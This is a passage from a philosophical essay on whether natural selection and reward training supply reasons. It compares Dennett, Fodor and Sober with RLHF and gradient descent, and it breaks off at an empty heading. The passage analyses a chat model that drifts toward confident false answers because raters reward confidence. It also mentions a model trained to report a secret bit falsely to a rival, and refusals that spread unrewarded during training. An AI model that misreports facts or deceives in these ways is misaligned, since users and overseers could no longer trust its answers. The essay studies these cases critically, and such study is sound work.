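Von Bülow keeps Dennett's rationales but rejects Mother Nature. His test is whether her beliefs could ever be false. Suppose Mother Nature "believes" that good eyesight helps animals survive. The only sign of this belief is that sharp-sighted animals do survive longer on average. For the belief to be false, their success would have to be luck, as it would be if lightning kept striking their short-sighted rivals. This could happen to a few animals, but hardly to great numbers over many generations. Mother Nature's settled beliefs therefore always match the facts, so we can cite the facts instead. We can't do this with people, because to explain why a driver failed to stop, we may have to say that he mistook the clutch for the brake.

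Once a trait stops helping, selection stops favouring it, so selection's belief, as von Bülow defines it, changes along with the facts. One might object that traits often outlast their usefulness, which looks like acting on an old belief, but in those cases only the trait is out of date.

Von Bülow thinks that even the design stance assumes too much about selection itself, because nothing designed it. An archaeologist who finds a hammer head can infer the shape of the missing handle because the two had to fit together, but we can't infer one part of natural selection from another in this way. He therefore proposes a "selection stance", which treats a process only as a filter that tends to increase some quality over time. In evolution that quality is reproductive success, and other qualities are good insofar as they contribute to it. Dennett's free-floating rationales are these connections,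 such as the one between feigning an injury and saving chicks. To find them we must still think about design, and sometimes about what a predator wants, but we needn't credit selection with any thoughts. Von Bülow holds that the rationales are real as long as some possible agent could understand and use them.

This removes very little that Dennett needs. The weakness of the selection stance is that it applies so widely. Von Bülow extends it to animals learning from reward and punishment, to computer programs that evolve solutions to problems and, tentatively, to the increase of entropy in physics. He even mentions sieving sand as a still more boring case. He suggests that the stance may capture a minimal form of normativity, but if a sieve qualifies, then "good" means only "likely to get through", which is far from a consideration that counts in favour of something.

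William Benzon would also drop the rationales, which he calls redundant in *Dan Dennett, “Everybody talks that way”* (2015), a post on his blog New Savanna. He argues that once a biologist has spotted the pattern in how bird, chicks and predator interact, adding a rationale doesn't help her predict anything further. To explain the pattern, she needs to know what each animal gains and loses by its behaviour, and she can work this out without mentioning rationales.

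Dennett could reply that biologists and programmers find the language of reasons too useful to give up. Benzon agrees that it is useful, but suggests this is because people are reusing mental abilities that evolved for dealing with one another. Similarly, ancient orators memorized speeches by imagining a walk through a temple and placing each point along the route. Irving Geis, an artist who drew complex biological molecules, used to imagine walking through them. The technique works because people are good at finding their way around, and nobody takes its success as evidence that a molecule is a building. Benzon also cites experiments in which many people fail a logic problem in abstract form but can manage it when it concerns relationships between people.

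If Benzon is right, the convenience of treating selection as an agent is poor evidence that selection resembles one. But his argument doesn't cast doubt on the pattern, including the fact that the display has lasted because it deceives predators. If "free-floating rationale" only names that fact, Dennett could drop the term and lose little. He would lose more if he wanted it to imply that the deception counts in favour of the display, because Benzon's pattern doesn't include that.

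### Flies, specks and polar bears

All of these views assume that the question of what a trait was selected for has an answer, even if a vague one. Fodor attacked that assumption in *Against Darwinism* (2008). In a pond where every small dark speck that passes a frog is a fly, a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at specks will eat the same meals and leave the same number of offspring. Any process that favours one therefore favours the other. Yet "selected for catching flies" and "selected for catching specks" seem to be different claims.

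Fodor calls "selected for" intensional (with an s), meaning that replacing a description with another that picks out the same things can turn a true statement into a false one. Belief is also intensional, since someone can believe that Venus is the Morning Star without believing that it is the Evening Star, although these are the same planet. Plain selection is not intensional, because if the fly-catching frogs survive and they are also the speck-catching frogs, then the speck-catching frogs survive. Fodor concludes that facts about which creatures survived can't settle which of their traits was selected for. The answer depends on what would have happened if the traits had not occurred together, for example if most of the specks had been pellets.

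Fodor considers whether a mind could settle which of two linked traits is being selected for. Granny breeds zinnias to sell at market, and the ones that fetch the best prices happen to have the most elaborate roots. She is selecting for price because price is what she has in mind. But natural selection has nothing in mind, and Fodor remarks of Mother Nature that "fictions can't select things, however hard they try". Laws about which traits succeed in which conditions could settle the question instead. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argue that there are probably no such laws, because what helps a creature depends so heavily on what kind of creature it is and where it lives. In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), they conclude that biologists can trace the particular causes by which a trait spread, but have no general theory of how traits evolve.

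In an earlier version of the argument, quoted on the blog Unspeak, Fodor asked whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their environment. The blogger objects that for polar bears in the wild these are the same trait. Even if they are two traits, we can imagine separating them by putting white bears on brown ground, where they would no longer match their surroundings. If white bears went hungry there and brown ones did well, that would be good evidence that matching is what matters.

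### Sober's toy

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober makes a general version of this reply. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) describes a toy that contains balls of three sizes and several discs with holes that are large in the top disc and smaller in each disc below. The largest balls are red, the middle-sized ones yellow and the smallest green. When someone turns the toy upside down, shakes it, turns it back and shakes it again, only the green balls reach the bottom.

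The small balls are also the only green ones, so any process that selects the small balls also selects the green ones. In Sober's terms, there is selection of green balls but selection for small size, because their size, not their color, gets them through the holes. By his definition, there is selection for a trait in a population when the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. Hearts, for instance, pump blood and make thumping noises, and there was selection of both traits but presumably selection for only the pumping.

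Now suppose someone adds a small red ball and a large green one. The red ball will fall to the bottom and the green one will stay at the top. This was true before anyone added them, because it depends on the sizes of the balls and the holes. Biologists can do something similar with two genes that always occur together. They disable one, then the other, then both, and compare how well the organisms survive and reproduce.

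Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini thought that critics had misread them. Sober took them to deny that there is any fact about which of two inseparable traits was selected for. In their replies for the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say it would be preposterous to deny that there is a fact about which trait causes fitness. They object that the theory of natural selection can't explain what distinguishes that trait from the one that accompanies it. They point out that scientists can run experiments to find out which trait is the cause, but natural selection can't. The toy can't run experiments either, yet it sorts the balls by size. Size has to make the difference to which balls get through, but nothing has to detect that it does.

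They also object that calling this selection for smallness depends on the user. A cook who sifts flour wants what falls through the sieve, while a prospector wants the gold that stays in the pan. Sober agrees that if he had stipulated that the aim was to stay at the top, rather than to reach the bottom, he would have called it selection for being big. Either way, the toy sorts by size, not colour. Sober says there is no such choice in nature, because selection there is for traits that enhance survival and reproduction. That answers Fodor, but neither the causal facts about which property made the difference nor a biologist's definition of success as reproduction gives an organism a reason to reproduce.

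Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also reply that Sober's definition makes the theory empty. If "selected for" means "causes reproductive success", they argue, selection can't explain that success, just as John's being a bachelor can't explain his being an unmarried man. But biologists usually want to explain why a trait is common now, and they can do so by citing a separate fact, that the trait caused reproductive success in earlier generations.

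As for laws, Sober points to models such as Ronald Fisher's account of sex ratios. In a population that mates at random, where sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, an excess of males produces selection for having daughters. This holds for possible populations as well as actual ones. Sober thinks that such models are true a priori when carefully stated, so anyone who insists that laws must be empirical won't call them laws. But we can use them to work out what would happen in other circumstances, which is what Fodor demanded.

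### What the reply costs Dennett

Dennett had used Sober's distinction well before this dispute. In his 1990 paper, he says that without selection for particular features we couldn't sustain any claims about function. He had written a few years earlier that selection can "choose" a design for one reason rather than another. His direct exchange with Fodor, on Leiter Reports (2007), was less helpful. Dennett suggested that Fodor was resisting a science of the mind because he wrongly feared it would leave no room for values. Fodor answered that he was finding it increasingly hard to tell Dennett's arguments from his rhetoric. Fodor's motives don't affect the argument about the frogs, and Sober's distinction is the better answer to it.

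But if Sober is right, Dennett loses one of his main grounds for saying that biology and psychology use a single sort of explanation. Dennett and Fodor both connect "selected for" with the vocabulary of minds. Fodor concludes that the theory of natural selection is in trouble because selection has no mind, and Dennett concludes that the vocabulary must be legitimate because the theory works. On Sober's account, the connection was never needed. Ringen also thought that biologists could do without Mother Nature's intentions, and Dennett replied in 1993 by pointing to the practical difficulty of identifying real cases of selection for a trait. But that difficulty is about evidence, and the toy sorts balls by size however we interpret it.

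### A reason, a function or a cause

Suppose again that a tendency like Allison's spread because it helped her ancestors raise children by keeping them calm. Dennett would see a reason for the tendency that isn't Allison's own. Von Bülow could agree, if "reason" means only that calm is good for raising children and that selection favoured what produced it. Millikan would say the tendency has a function, which it fails to perform if Allison explains the letters away but still lies awake. Rouse would look for reasons in what Allison could say to the teacher, and would find none in her ancestry, only a lineage that continued. Benzon would see only a pattern, while Fodor would see only a chain of particular causes.

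None of these histories meets the intent clause as it stands. A function is the most promising substitute for an intention because both set a standard of success, which a bare cause doesn't. But anyone who claims that the false belief has a function must first show that the belief's own effects helped preserve the tendency. Parents who explained away bad news may also have been more cheerful in general, and the cheerfulness alone may have preserved the tendency. The same doubt applies to a chat model whose training rewarded answers that were both confident and false, although researchers can vary confidence and falsehood separately in that case.

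## The case that gradient descent supplies reasons in the same sense

Dennett compared learning with natural selection in his 1975 essay "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away" (reprinted in *Brainstorms*), eight years before he named free-floating rationales. The law of effect, which behaviourists had made central to psychology, is the principle that animals tend to repeat actions that brought them a reward. Training neural networks with rewards works on the same principle, so if Dennett's comparison holds for animals, it may hold for those networks too.

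### A population of habits

Dennett describes an animal's links between stimulus and response as a "population" whose members form more or less at random. Rewards select the useful links by making them more likely to recur. The rest die out because they fail to reproduce; nothing kills them, since any single response lasts only a moment. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) had already drawn the parallel with natural selection after repeating B. F. Skinner's experiment in which animals received food at intervals. They wanted one set of principles for how new behaviour arises and another for how reinforcement eliminates most of it.

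The comparison appealed to Dennett because psychology has to explain intelligence without assuming it. A theory that puts a clever little man in the brain leaves his intelligence unexplained. Darwin's theory avoids this mistake in biology by starting from a process without purposes, and the Law of Effect avoids it in psychology. Dennett didn't think the behaviourists' version could explain all learning, but the comparison requires only that some learning works by selection. Someone who hands over his wallet at gunpoint for the first time, for example, has never been rewarded for doing so, and Skinner could only suppose that something relevantly similar must have happened to him before.

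Dennett adds that an animal can't learn from dying, so natural selection gave animals inner signals, such as pain and the effects of food, that stand in for survival. In his words, death "delegated its selective function to pain". Some mutants would have had unsuitable signals and learned the wrong things. In RLHF, people delegate their judgement to a reward model in much the same way. A reward model that overvalues confidence is like an unsuitable signal, because it still selects among answers but favours some that the raters would have rejected if they had known the facts.

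### The replicator equation

The likeness is partly mathematical. Suppose a model has three ways of replying to the question about the composer: it can admit doubt, state a date confidently or refuse to answer. It has one adjustable number, θ_i, for each reply i, and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = e^(θ_i) / Σ_j e^(θ_j)

Each reply has a rating r_i. The average rating, r̄ = Σ p_i r_i, counts each reply in proportion to how often the model gives it, and training tries to raise this average. The gradient of r̄ with respect to θ_i works out as p_i(r_i − r̄), so an ordinary gradient step raises θ_i by

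η p_i (r_i − r̄)

Because p_i appears in this formula, a reply that the model hardly ever gives gains very slowly, however good its rating. A variant called the natural policy gradient corrects for this. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change rather than by how much the θs change, and for a softmax this cancels the factor p_i. Each θ_i then rises by η(r_i − r̄). When the θs change slightly, p_i changes by p_i times the amount by which θ_i's change exceeds the average change. Here the average change is zero, so for small steps

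change in p_i = η p_i (r_i − r̄)

This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, where p_i is the share of a population that follows strategy i and r_i is that strategy's payoff. A strategy spreads if its payoff is above the population average. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) used this connection to design a training algorithm for games such as poker.

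In the composer case, suppose the model starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the replies earn ratings of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1. The average rating is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.49. With a step size of 0.5, one step has this effect:

| Reply | Share before | Rating | Rating minus average | Change | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits doubt | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.09 | −0.0225 | 0.478 |
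| Asserts confidently | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.41 | +0.0615 | 0.362 |
| Refuses | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.39 | −0.039 | 0.161 |

Admitting doubt is still the most common reply, but its share has started to fall. If the ratings stay the same and training continues, nearly all replies will eventually be confident assertions.

The formula is only approximate for a step this large. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the exact rule, which multiplies each share by e raised to the power of the step size times the reply's value, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. The resulting shares are 0.473, 0.364 and 0.163. With the same step size, the ordinary gradient moves the shares in the same directions but more slowly, to 0.489, 0.319 and 0.192.

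The difference in speed can matter. Hennes and colleagues describe a guessing game in which the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. By the time of the switch, a learner using the ordinary gradient has almost stopped playing tails, so it takes a long time to start again. The replicator equation avoids this problem because a rare strategy grows at the same proportional rate as a common one with the same advantage. But in both methods, a strategy has an advantage when its rating is above the average. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) finds that the update in proximal policy optimization, an algorithm developers have often used for RLHF, also takes the replicator form in the limit of continuous time.

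All of this assumes that each reply has its own adjustable number. A language model has billions of weights, and nearly all of its answers depend on the same ones. A training step that makes it more confident about composers may also make it more confident about medicines. Genes that affect several traits cause a similar complication in biology, where the simple equation also describes an idealized case.

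### What the shift is for

The update contains shares, ratings, an average and a step size. None of these represents falsehood, what the reader will believe, or a wish to mislead anyone. If the raters can't check the date, the numbers are the same whether or not the composer died in 1847.

The shift can have a purpose even though the update has no term for a wish to mislead. Dennett admired Darwin's theory because it explains purposes by a process that doesn't already contain them. If the update had needed such a term, the wish would have been left unexplained. Similarly, the plovers' broken-wing display is there because it deceives foxes, even though the arithmetic of births and deaths includes nothing about foxes' beliefs.

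The shift towards confidence also passes the test that separated the plover's display from a wing that happens to be broken. Confident replies became more common because they earned high ratings. If the raters had instead given 0.9 to admitting doubt and 0.4 to the confident reply, the average rating would have been 0.59, and the same step would have raised the share of doubtful replies to about 0.578 and cut the share of confident ones to about 0.272. So we can answer "what for" as well as "how come" by saying that the model has become more confident because confidence earns approval.

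That is a weaker claim than saying that the model gives false answers in order to deceive. In Sober's terms, there was selection for confidence in this example. If the confident answer was false, there was also selection of a false answer, but nothing so far shows that its falsehood helped. It might have helped indirectly, if the rater gave the answer 0.9 because its tone led her to think that the model knew the date. A misleading effect on the rater would then be part of the explanation, much as the effect on the fox is in the plover's case, but we can't tell from the score alone why she gave it.

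### Functions for parts of a network

Most philosophers who explain functions by selection have had evolution in mind, but several have extended the idea to learning. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea says that learning from feedback, like natural selection, can give a system's outputs a function. He also requires the system to produce the outcome robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions. If feedback has strengthened a model's confident style, that style could meet both requirements even though the model didn't inherit it from an ancestor.

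Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply a theory like Millikan's to training. They hold that the function of a configuration of weights depends on the part it played in reducing error. One of their examples, from Li and colleagues, is a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers could use probes to determine from the network's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited these activations, the network's predictions changed to match, so it was using the information.

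The Othello model is a good example for anyone who thinks gradient descent supplies reasons. No engineer designed its internal representation of the board, and the training data didn't contain one. The best explanation for the representation is that keeping track of the squares helps the model predict the next move. This seems as much a rationale as the one Dennett finds in the caddis larva's food sieve.

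It is less clear what such functions are about. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses internal states whose relations to each other mirror relations among things outside the system. Certain cells in a rat's brain mirror places in this way, and according to several models the rat uses the match to plan a route. In language models, words for similar colours produce similar activations. Williams argues that such a match isn't enough for representation, because matches are very easy to find. The system must also use the match in a way that explains its success at some task. This is harder to show for a model that deals only in text. Its states may match the structure of colours only because writing about colours has a similar structure, and the match with the writing may explain its success instead.

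The same doubt applies to the state that marks 1847 as probably false. Its function might be to track the composer's death or how writers talk about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are optimistic that text-only models can have states about the world, particularly after RLHF, because their histories connect them to it in the right way. They add that this would not show that a model understands anything or has a conception of truth, and it would not make the reasons the model's own. Feedback might matter because raters can compare an answer with the facts, so the facts can influence which weights training keeps. For a little-known composer that influence may be slight, because if a rater can't check the date, her rating reflects only her opinion of the tone.

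### Directed change

In natural selection, mutations arise without regard to whether they will help, whereas gradient descent moves each weight in a direction it has computed. Goldstein and Levinstein call this the crucial disanalogy, but they think it makes no difference to whether training creates functions, since both processes establish a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

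Reward training also differs from natural selection less than it seems to. The model uses its current weights to sample replies before anything has scored them. Some of these replies happen to be confident, just as some moths happen to have blotches on their wings. The training procedure adds direction afterwards, when it calculates how to change the weights to make well-rated replies more likely.

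A process can also have a direction without having foresight. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) gave a model three habits for answering questions labelled with a year. Each habit was to answer questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuse later ones. At first the model mostly followed the 2024 habit. Reward training on questions labelled 2025 moved it to the 2025 habit in 81% of cases, and training on 2026 then moved it to the 2026 habit in 96%. It never answered a question labelled 2027. The researchers had built the model so that none of its habits would, but training also did nothing to push it towards a habit that would have served it better a year later, since each round favoured what worked on the questions at hand.

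A more serious worry is that because gradient descent is directed, its reasons might not be free-floating. The gradient is a list of numbers that carry information about how each weight affects the score, and the training procedure uses them for that information. If this counts as representing, then the procedure represents that a certain small change would help, which natural selection never does.

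However, training may represent which changes help without representing why they help, which is the reason that matters here. The gradient may indicate that one weight should rise by a millionth and another should fall by two millionths, and so on for billions of weights, but none of these entries represents the fact that raters like confidence. Someone who knew that fact could predict how training would affect answers about painters and battles as well as composers, and that the effect would stop if the raters changed their minds. Dennett introduced rationales for patterns of this kind.

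A critic might still object that gradient descent responds to effects a change would have, whereas a selected-effects function depends on effects a trait has actually had. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe training methods as essentially making small changes to the weights and checking whether those changes would have improved the score. The objection does fit a single step. But training consists of many steps, each starting from the weights the last one left. Once a change is made, it affects the model's later replies, and if those score badly, later steps tend to reverse it. By the end of training, the weights are as they are largely because of how the model performed with them.

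### One network

Evolution works on populations, in which some organisms leave more offspring than others, but training usually alters a single network, which doesn't die or reproduce.

Dennett dealt with the same difference in 1975 by describing a population of habits inside one animal. A model's probabilities for its possible replies can play the same role as that population. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions this "population-policy equivalence" between the shares of a population and the choices of a single learner. In the composer example, the rivals are three replies that one model might give to one question.

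Barzdukas and colleagues created this kind of rivalry on purpose. They fine-tuned a small language model on two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. The model gave its character's name with each answer, and the two names were about equally likely. They then rewarded the model for correct answers, using only questions labelled A, and it came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and its accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero, although the two sets contained the same questions. When they trained it on B instead, Bob became the dominant character.

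The experiment also shows that one has to be careful in stating what a behavior is for. The reward training rewarded correct answers to A questions and included no B questions, so refusing B questions earned nothing. The refusals spread anyway because they came with Alice. So selection can give a model a striking new habit that has no rationale of its own.

Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist, has gone further and argued that a population isn't needed for the mathematics at all. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, a paper from 2015, had described a deeper unification of natural selection with learning algorithms as an open problem. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, offers one. He starts from an equation that biologists use to divide up the change in the average value of a trait:

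change in average θ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here θ is the trait and w is relative fitness, the factor by which a variant's share grows. The first term, the covariance between fitness and the trait, measures the extent to which fitter variants have more of the trait. The second is the average change in the trait within variants, weighted by their fitness. In the composer case, let θ be 1 for a confident reply and 0 for the others. The fitnesses are 0.955 for admitting doubt, 1.205 for confidence and 0.805 for refusing. The covariance is 0.0615, which equals the rise in the share of confident replies. The second term is zero because a reply's confidence doesn't change when its share does.

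Frank then lets the variants crowd closer and closer together until there is in effect only one. The slope of fitness across the population becomes the gradient at a single point, and the result is

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is usually the gradient of performance. The matrix M rescales the step; it is the variation among members of a population, or, in a training algorithm, depends on how the algorithm scales its steps. The term b covers influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. Natural selection, stochastic gradient descent (which estimates the gradient from small batches of examples) and its widely used refinement Adam are special cases.

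This is good evidence that a mathematical description of selection doesn't require a population, but not evidence of reasons. Frank himself describes the law as a notation for dividing change into parts. The Price equation is true of any change in an average, including the change in the average size of the balls in Sober's toy as the large ones get stuck. The balls have no rationale, so sharing an equation with natural selection isn't enough for one.

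A better reason to put gradient descent with the plovers is that it builds things. The toy doesn't change the size of any ball. Natural selection turned vague blotches into eyespots by adding small improvements to earlier ones, and gradient descent turned random weights into a model of an Othello board in a similar way. A river also deepens its channel bit by bit, and a deeper channel draws in more water, which deepens it further, yet few people think the channel is there for a reason. But a river can make little except channels, whereas a network can become many different things depending on which effects training favours. Cappelen and Dever imagine a network that learns to assign credit scores from old cases judged by human assessors. They point out that with different training data, the same program might have learned to judge people's politics or guess their favourite films. To explain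 why it became what it did, we have to say what training favoured. The difference between the river and the network may be only one of degree, but Dennett thinks reasons came into the world by degrees.

### Copied text

The comparison is weakest for the first phase of training, in which the network learns to predict text. This phase makes whichever word comes next in the text more likely, and nothing rates one continuation against another.

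Suppose instead that the three replies are possible continuations of a training text, again with probabilities of 0.5 for admitting doubt, 0.3 for the confident statement and 0.2 for refusal, and that the text continues with the confident statement. An ordinary gradient step raises the θ for that statement by η × (1 − 0.3) and lowers each of the others by η times its own probability. The changes are +0.7η for the confident statement, −0.5η for admitting doubt and −0.2η for refusal. The θ for admitting doubt falls the most because that was the more probable of the two replies that didn't match the text, even if it was the better answer. The θ for the confident statement rises because that statement was in the text, whatever effect it has on a reader.

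A confident style that a model picks up this way therefore has a "how come" but no "what for" of its own, though it may borrow one from the writing it copies. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) doubts that language models are sources of mental content, but argues that the words they produce are meaningful because they belong to a language that already existed. He bases this partly on Millikan's theory of linguistic meaning. Tone may similarly get its purpose from existing practice. Editors of reference books leave out hedges to save space, and because they expect someone to have checked the dates. A model that copies their tone also leaves out hedges, but without the checking that the editors relied on.

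Learning to predict text can still give parts of a network functions. The Othello network learned only by prediction, and its data contained no internal board to copy. Training shaped the network's internal board according to what it contributed to the predictions. So the objection applies much more to the style of the output than to the machinery that produces it.

In the composer case, this means dividing the model's confidence into two parts. The initial 0.3 may be mostly imitation. The ratings explain the rise from 0.3 to 0.362, and earning approval is the rationale for that rise only.

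### Raters and engineers

Unlike natural selection, training involves engineers who choose the reward and raters who compare answers. A reason that one of them had in mind isn't free-floating. If a company told its raters to prefer confident answers because customers like them, the model's confidence would be more like a Pekingese's flat face, which breeders selected for a reason, than a plover's distraction display, which evolved without anyone having a reason in mind.

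Developers usually have some of the reasons in mind. They want helpful answers, and they choose a training method that they expect to produce them. But they don't usually want unfounded confidence, and a rater who prefers the firmer of two answers may have no view about firmness and may only think that answer seems better. As the tests of reward models showed, the preference can carry over to wrong answers. Here people have the general aim of training in mind, but not the reason for this particular result.

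The reward model is a harder case, because it responds to confidence and may well represent it internally. But it can do so without representing why the chat model became confident. A bird that hesitates in front of a moth may represent the spots on the moth's wings as eyes. Moths have those spots because birds react this way, but the bird doesn't know that. Similarly, the reward model can shape the chat model's answers by scoring confident ones highly, without representing what those scores do to the chat model.

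## The case that learned reasons belong to the model itself

The reason for a chat model's confidence might belong to the model itself, even if the engineers, the raters and the reward model never represented it. The philosopher Fred Dretske's theory offers the best hope of showing this. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that learning can turn what an animal's internal states indicate into the animal's own reasons for acting, whereas an instinct fixed by evolution gives the individual no such reason.

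### Dretske's learned reasons

Dretske wanted to defend everyday explanations of behavior against the challenge from physiology. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) introduces his theory with the example of Fred, who walks into the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. But Fred's legs move because nerve signals make his muscles contract. A biologist could in principle explain that without mentioning drinks or beliefs, which seems to leave nothing for Fred's reasons to explain.

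Dretske replied that we can ask two causal questions. Suppose a friend's garage door opens whenever the day gets hot. It opened just now because the heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit. Dretske called this the triggering cause. We can also ask why the thermostat controls the garage door rather than the furnace. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house, or perhaps it was a joke. The answer is the structuring cause, which explains why the system is arranged so that heat opens the door. Dretske left triggering causes to biology and looked for reasons among the structuring causes.

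He found them in learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When red pellets are in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state, which at first has no special connection with eating. The bird pecks at things as it explores, the red pellets taste good, and the state gradually comes to cause pecking. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in that state would not have paid off reliably, and the connection would not have formed. As Butlin puts Dretske's theory, an output of type B is an action if it meets three conditions:

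1. Internal states of some type R are correlated with a feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of type B when it is in R-states.
3. This learning happens partly because R-states are correlated with E.

The third condition makes the reason the bird's own. Once the bird meets it, Dretske says, the state has the function of indicating red pellets and so represents them. He is even willing to call the state a belief. The bird pecks because of what this state indicates, and the bird's own experience gave the state this role.

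A state of a plover's brain may indicate a nearby fox and cause the broken-wing display. But if that connection is innate, only the lives of the plover's ancestors explain it. Dretske made a similar point about a plant, the scarlet gilia. Its flowers change colour at the height of summer, so something inside it must track the season and cause the change, but the plant hasn't learned to do this and has no reason of its own for it.

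Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, also connects ownership with learning. He argues that people aren't born agents but become agents by acting on the world and noticing what happens. Any reasons they have are theirs because they learned which behaviour succeeds. His example is a simple program that has to block an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow before each move, and the program has to learn what the arrows mean. Rewards strengthen some of its internal connections, so the designers don't decide in advance which ones will control its moves. Räz points out that the program contains no representation of reasons or intentions. He claims only that it can come to own the mechanism behind its behaviour, which is less than owning a reason.

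### From the bird to the network

Gradient descent is more like the bird's learning than the plover's evolution. Selection acted on plovers that died long ago, whereas training changes the same network that later answers the question. If learning gives the bird a reason of its own, training might do the same for a network.

But the model's own reason might have nothing to do with deception. In the composer case, an internal state marks the claim about 1847 as probably false. Under Dretske's third condition, this state gives the model a reason for its answer only if training connected the two partly because the state was correlated with falsehood. If raters rewarded confidence whether or not the date was right, training could instead have connected the answer to a state that indicates that the user wants a date. The model's own reason for answering firmly would then be that someone had asked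 for a date.

The model that learned to tell a rival the wrong value of a secret bit is a better candidate. Training rewarded it for reporting the opposite of the bit, so tracking the bit made a state useful for producing the false answer.

A different objection is that a network's purposes belong to whoever built it. Nanay argues that a computer's purposes derive from its programmer in a way that human purposes don't derive from natural selection. A thing doesn't derive from everything that helped cause it. Nanay's shirt is white partly because he avoided dripping coffee on it, but its colour doesn't derive from his carefulness. In contrast, the fact that a programmer designed a computer to do a certain calculation is enough to explain why that is the computer's function.

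Natural selection can't explain the function of someone's heart so directly, because it acted on the hearts of ancestors. We first have to say what makes those hearts and this one the same type of thing. Nanay argues that neither shape nor descent settles this, since a malformed heart is still a heart, and an eagle's wing is descended from an amphibian's foreleg but isn't a foreleg. Having the same function would settle it, but we can't rely on function here because it is what we're trying to explain.

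A trained network fits neither side of this contrast well. We can work out the functions of a pocket calculator's internal states from its engineers' plans, but we usually can't do this for a trained network's states, such as the Othello network's representation of the board. Training also shaped the same network that now has these states, so we don't need to match them with the parts of any ancestor. Nanay doesn't conclude that computers can't think. He even remarks that denying that their purposes are derived was becoming more promising, because some systems had acquired impressive abilities without relying on built-in routines.

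### Dennett's reply

According to Butlin, Dennett (1991) objected to Dretske in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* that it isn't clear why the match between environment, internal state and behaviour has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. A second bird might hatch with the connection the first bird had to learn, because its ancestors ate better when they pecked at red pellets. In both birds, the same kind of state indicates red pellets and causes pecking, and the connection exists because such states went along with red pellets. If it doesn't matter whether this happened within one lifetime or over many, either both birds have the reason or neither does.

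For a chat model, this reply removes the advantage that training seemed to have over evolution, but the model may still have reasons of its own. According to Räz, Dennett wrote in 2003 that artificial agents can acquire their own reasons through gradual learning, as their designers hand over control. This is consistent with the reply to Dretske, because learning can be one way to acquire reasons without being the only way.

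One defence of Dretske is that without the learning requirement, thermostats and scarlet gilias would count as agents. Butlin finds this simple but unsatisfying, and suggests that agents may also need some independence from the information that went into making them. The bird that learned about pellets has added something to what its genes supplied, unlike the bird that hatched with the habit. Butlin admits that a full defence needs more than this, but grants Dretske the point so that he can discuss a different problem.

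Dretske changed his view of what learning contributes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes his example of ocean bacteria whose tiny magnets guide them down to mud with little oxygen. If someone uses a bar magnet to lead them upwards, it is unclear whether they have made a mistake, because the magnets' function may be to indicate the mud or only the direction of the magnetic field. In 1986, Dretske held that a creature represents something definite only if it can learn new signs of the same thing, which seemed to rule out representation by innate senses. By 1988 he required learning only for content that explains behaviour. On this view, a plover with a purely innate display might still represent the fox, but what it represents wouldn't be its reason for the display.

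### Does a history of learning explain an action?

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, thinks that Dretske looks for reasons in the wrong place. When we ask why someone opened a window, we aren't asking how he learned to open windows. We would accept that he opened it because he wanted fresh air, even if we were convinced that he had come into existence five minutes earlier. Butlin takes the opposite view of a similar case. He thinks that a perfect replica of an adult that emerged by chance from a swamp would not immediately be an agent.

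Ludwig also objects that the representation comes too late to explain how the bird's internal state came to cause pecking. On Dretske's theory, the state represents red pellets only once learning has given it control over pecking because of what it indicates. By then the state already causes pecking, and its earlier correlation with pellets explains why. Someone might reply that mentioning the representation is a way of pointing to the earlier correlation, but Ludwig asks why we don't simply mention the correlation. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants more than a free-floating rationale, because a correlation during training is not yet a reason that the network has.

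Another difficulty is that beliefs don't have fixed effects. Someone who believes that a colleague has insulted him may hit back, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. In Dretske's bird, by contrast, learning has connected a state to one kind of movement. Lockery and Stich conclude that the theory fits what biologists know about conditioning and that its notion of representation is useful in animal psychology, but that it is a poor model of human thought. A chat model's habit of sounding confident may be simple enough to fit the theory, but Allison's belief about her daughter is harder to fit because it affects how she reads letters, talks to the teacher and plans her evenings.

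### A classifier that meets the conditions

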